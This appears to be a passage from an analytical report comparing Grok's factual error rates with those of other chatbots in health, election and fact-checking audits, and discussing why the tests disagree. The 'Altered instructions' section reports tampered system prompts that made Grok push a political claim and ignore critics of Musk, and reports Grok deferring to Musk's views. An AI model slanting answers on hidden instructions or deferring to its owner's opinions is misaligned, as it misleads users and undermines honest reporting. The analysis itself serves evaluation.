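The statistics in the paper's abstract show that Grok gave 15 highly problematic answers, not 29 as the press release says. The five chatbots gave 49 such answers in total (19.6% of 250), so an equal share would be 9.8 each. The abstract reports a z-score of 2.07 for Grok, which measures how many standard deviations its count was above that share. The standard deviation for this kind of table is √(9.8 × 0.8 × 0.804), or about 2.51. A count of 15 gives (15 − 9.8)/2.51 = 2.07, which matches the reported value, while a count of 29 would give 7.6. Grok's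 29 problematic answers were therefore 15 highly problematic ones, or 30% of its answers, and 14 somewhat problematic ones.

The evidence that Grok was worse than its rivals is weak. Grok gave only three more problematic answers than ChatGPT, and Tiller and colleagues found no significant difference in quality among the five chatbots overall (p = 0.566). Grok did give significantly more highly problematic answers than expected when that result is taken alone (p = 0.038). But with five chatbots and three ratings, there are 15 such comparisons, and about one in 20 will look significant by chance.

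The 58% isn't a hallucination rate either, because the raters paid particular attention to false balance, and an answer could do badly by giving unscientific claims too much weight without inventing anything. The researchers also worded their questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, which they acknowledge may have exaggerated how often problems occur. Open-ended questions, such as which supplements are best for overall health, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

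The study shows that all five chatbots invented references. When asked for lists of ten scientific references, none of them produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts.

Grok's ranking also varies across other medical studies. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested references on the intensive care of brain injuries and similar conditions. Grok 4 fabricated 50% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and DeepSeek V3 about 8%. The gap between Grok and GPT-5.3 wasn't statistically significant, and their error rates were almost equal when the researchers also counted less serious errors. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, models analyzed the causes of safety incidents. Grok 3 hallucinated in 29% of cases, close to GPT-4o's 32%, while OpenAI's o3 did so in 61% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11%.

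*Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research* shows that the ranking can depend on what researchers count. When the researchers asked for articles on the toxicity of aflatoxin, a poison produced by mold, all 30 of Grok's articles were valid, compared with 27 of ChatGPT's. But Grok's hallucination score, which counts errors in the details, was 12, twice ChatGPT's score of 6. The researchers repeated a single query three times, so neither result supports a general ranking.

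### Elections and political claims

Grok did worse in a test by Forum AI, a company co-founded in 2025 by Campbell Brown, Meta's former head of news partnerships. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news and published the results on 20 May 2026. Nearly 36% of all answers about elections contained at least one factual error, compared with nearly 52% of Grok's, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. If each chatbot answered the same number of election questions, the other three averaged about 31%.

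That is a large gap, but Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from specialists in foreign affairs and geopolitics. A grading model may be harder on one chatbot's style or political slant than on another's, and Forum AI reported that Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right while the other chatbots' leaned left. Forum AI also stands to gain if AI developers and the public want outside evaluations. Anthropic responded to the results by asking to review the data. The result may still be right, but human graders should check a sample of the answers before anyone relies on the size of the gap.

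Grok wasn't the worst on every measure. Forum AI found that ChatGPT cited state-owned media in 51% of its answers about foreign policy, compared with 44% for Grok and 35% for the four chatbots together. An answer that cites state media can still be true, so these figures measure sourcing rather than hallucination.

The August 2026 test by Just Facts, in which Grok had the lowest share of valid links, also compared the chatbots' answers. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu. Badacze alarmują*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, gives separate results for questions about false beliefs from the political right and from the left.

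| Chatbot | Correct when the false belief was from the right | Correct when it was from the left | Total correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91% | 81% | 84 |
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% | 81 |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% | 81 |
| Grok | 73% | 84% | 80 |

*The totals are calculated. The percentages fit a split of 33 questions about beliefs from the right and 67 about beliefs from the left, which also gives the reported total of 326 correct answers.*

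The differences between the four totals are small enough to be due to chance. Grok made about as many errors as the others, but it was more likely to accept false claims from the right and less likely to accept those from the left. If the test had contained equal numbers of each, Grok would have scored several points below its rivals. An audit's choice of topics can therefore change the ranking even if the grading is fair.

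### Full Fact's trial with online rumours

In February 2026, Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, began asking chatbots about claims it was about to debunk. For each claim, its reporters wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to five models through the companies' APIs. They repeated the question after publishing their article. In August, Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months.

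| Model | Listed errors that involved it |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 |

*Counted from Full Fact's list. Many of the 39 entries involve more than one model.*

Grok was involved in two-thirds of the errors, and in half of those it was the only model that answered incorrectly. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so error rates can't be calculated. But it asked the models the same questions, so a gap of 26 to 12 is hard to dismiss.

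Of Grok's 26 errors, 22 concerned pictures or videos. It treated an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances as a real scene from an arson attack in London, and it misidentified a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. One of the other four errors was a false claim that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected the quotation and then denied that Mamdani was the mayor.

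OpenAI objected that Full Fact hadn't tested the ordinary ChatGPT product and had given the models links to social media posts instead of the image files. The second objection is important because a model that can't open a picture has only the question and perhaps the text of the post to go on, so it may be guessing. It should then decline to answer, and a confident reply that the picture is real is still a hallucination. But the trial may be weak evidence of how well the same models judge pictures that users upload.

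Google complained that the Gemini models were out of date and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them, but Full Fact's articles were online by then. X didn't respond to Full Fact's questions about Grok.

Full Fact's first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, followed in October 2026 and gives a milder picture. From mid-July, the charity's staff asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers scored the answers for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions.

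Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. The common faults were outdated figures, missing caveats about differences between the UK's four nations, and answers that changed from day to day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news article, reports that DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude gave an old weekly payment rate for asylum seekers, £8.86 instead of £9.95.

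Gemini also reported that 12,210 people had crossed the Channel in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had correctly subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to and including 1 August, 14,526, but did not subtract the arrivals on 1 August, so its figure was too high.

These examples show that Grok's rivals make the same sort of error on public facts, though 22 questions are too few to rank chatbots in general. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year and promises on its project page, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, to publish the results in full. The page doesn't name a funder for the benchmark.

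### Why the tests disagree

The instructions differ, and there is good evidence that this matters. AA-Omniscience includes an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, while Full Fact's reporters asked questions of the sort a member of the public might ask. Grok 4 did better in Kalai and colleagues' experiment when the question stated a penalty for errors. A model that readily declines to answer in a benchmark may therefore guess in conversation.

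The tests also used different versions of Grok. The 17% rate is for Grok 4.20, while Tiller and colleagues tested Grok 2, Just Facts tested Grok 4.3, and Full Fact requested Grok 4 without specifying a version. Grok 2 dates from August 2024, so its health answers can't contradict a score from April 2026. Version differences explain less of the disagreement with the 2026 audits, because xAI had released more cautious models by then. Running the latest model through both kinds of test in the same week would show how much of the disagreement remains.

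The tasks also require different abilities. AA-Omniscience tests settled facts and uses no pictures, whereas 22 of Grok's 26 errors in Full Fact's trial concerned images or footage, often from events only hours old. A model can decline to answer a question about a court case when it lacks the information, yet still guess when shown a burning building it can't identify. This explanation fits Full Fact's evidence, but it doesn't account for why Grok did so much worse than ChatGPT and Gemini on the same pictures.

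One possible reason is that Grok relies on posts on X, where false captions spread quickly. xAI's explanation of an incident in July 2025 is some evidence that posts can mislead it. Grok's account on X had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and the company blamed a software update that, for 16 hours, had made the account susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. But this was one incident with a known fault, and it concerned the tone and opinions of the replies more than their facts.

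Grok also uses conventional sources, such as the BBC, which it cited often in Stanford's audit of news answers. None of the audits compared Grok's answers with and without access to X, so it remains a conjecture that Grok's reliance on X posts explains its errors in those audits.

Results also differ because the studies used different graders. In AA-Omniscience, a model compares short answers with a reference answer. Forum AI used its own model to judge the election answers, while people judged the answers in the health study and Full Fact's work. No one has run the different graders on the same set of Grok's answers, so it is unknown how much this affects Grok in particular.

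### Public replies on X

Most chatbots answer one person in private. On X, anyone can tag Grok under a post to ask whether the post is true, and Grok replies publicly in the thread. Perplexity runs a similar account, but Grok is built into X and belongs to the company that owns the network. A wrong reply can mislead everyone who reads the thread, and people who already believe the post can cite the reply as an independent check.

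Users also tend to ask Grok about a claim while it is spreading, when reliable reports may not exist yet. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined about 130,000 posts from the early days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. When users asked about an AI-generated video of a damaged airport, some of Grok's replies said the airport had been hit, and others posted within minutes denied it. Full Fact documented a similar failure after the Metropolitan Police shared a video of a crowd at a "Unite the Kingdom" rally in London. Grok falsely claimed that the footage came from an anti-lockdown protest in 2020.

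In Full Fact's trial, Grok corrected several errors after the charity published its articles, and cited some of those articles as its source. Its later answers were therefore often better, but they depended on human fact-checkers. People who asked in the first hours had already received the wrong answer, and corrections given to later users didn't reach them.

These cases don't show that Grok is wrong more often than another chatbot would be in the same position. ChatGPT made some of the same mistakes in Full Fact's trial. The difference is that Grok's mistakes are public, which does more harm and makes them easier to find. Journalists can search Grok's replies on X but not other people's conversations with ChatGPT. A comparison based on press coverage would therefore overcount Grok's errors relative to its rivals'.

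### Altered instructions

Some of Grok's best-known falsehoods weren't hallucinations. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users on X asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic, and that this violated company policies. The company promised to publish the system prompts and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

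Grok was following its instructions, and xAI could stop the replies by changing the prompt, without retraining the model. Recalling facts more accurately or saying "I don't know" more often wouldn't have prevented the replies.

When some users asked Grok why it kept raising the subject, it replied that its creators had told it to. Grok could report that the instruction existed because it was in the input. But an instruction doesn't necessarily show who wrote it, and xAI said it had not approved the change. Grok's explanation may therefore have been partly a guess.

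An earlier change came to light in February 2025, when users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company removed it. These incidents are evidence about xAI's control over Grok's instructions, but other companies also write hidden instructions for their chatbots and could slant the answers in the same way.

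A preference can also appear without an explicit instruction. In July 2025, Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched X for Musk's posts before it answered. Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told it to, and thought the behavior was probably unintended. Grok's reasoning suggested that it connected its own opinions with those of Musk, who owns the company that made it. Willison had asked for an opinion, so this wasn't a hallucination, but the same habit could affect Grok's answers to factual questions on which Musk has taken a position.

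Forum AI and Just Facts both found that Grok's errors leaned in a different political direction from those of its rivals. Instructions, training data and the choice of search results could each produce that pattern, and the audits can't separate their effects.

### Whether the errors have the same causes

Kalai and colleagues' theorem about rare facts applies to Grok's base model as well as its rivals'. But the studies of internal activity used Claude, Gemma, Llama and other models, so the details of their findings may not apply to Grok.

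The best evidence from Grok itself comes from the Nature study, whose consistency check removed almost exactly the same share of wrong answers from Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of each model's wrong answers therefore changed when the researchers repeated the question, as the invented birthdays did. We would expect this if Grok guesses when it lacks a fact, for the same reasons as the other two.

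Grok may also have inherited some errors directly from OpenAI's models. In 2026, Musk admitted that xAI had partly distilled Grok from them. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. If the teacher's output contains an invented date, the student may learn it as a fact. The student can also learn to answer questions even when it lacks the facts that the teacher has.

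OpenAI's output can also reach Grok through web pages in its training data. In December 2023, Grok refused a user's request on the grounds that it would violate OpenAI's policy, although OpenAI did not run Grok. Igor Babuschkin, then an engineer at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had accidentally included some of it in Grok's training data. Any developer that trains a model on recent web pages runs the same risk.

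Musk's admission doesn't establish how much of Grok's training came from distillation, which versions it affected, or whether it made any of them hallucinate more. Distillation can also pass on useful behavior. If the teacher model declines questions it can't answer, the student model may learn to decline too, though not necessarily the questions it can't answer itself. Distillation also doesn't make two models the same. Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored nearly the same on SimpleQA, but models with equal scores can give quite different wrong answers.

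Comparing the wrong answers would be a better test. If distillation had passed on many of OpenAI's errors, Grok should share more specific mistakes with ChatGPT than with unrelated models. Full Fact's list allows a rough check. Before the charity published its articles, Grok shared four of the listed false answers with ChatGPT, four with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Grok's errors therefore resembled ChatGPT's no more than they resembled Gemini's. But the numbers are small, and most of the cases concern pictures newer than the models' training data, so inherited facts would matter little. A closed-book test with thousands of questions would be much more informative if its owner published each model's wrong answers as well as its score.
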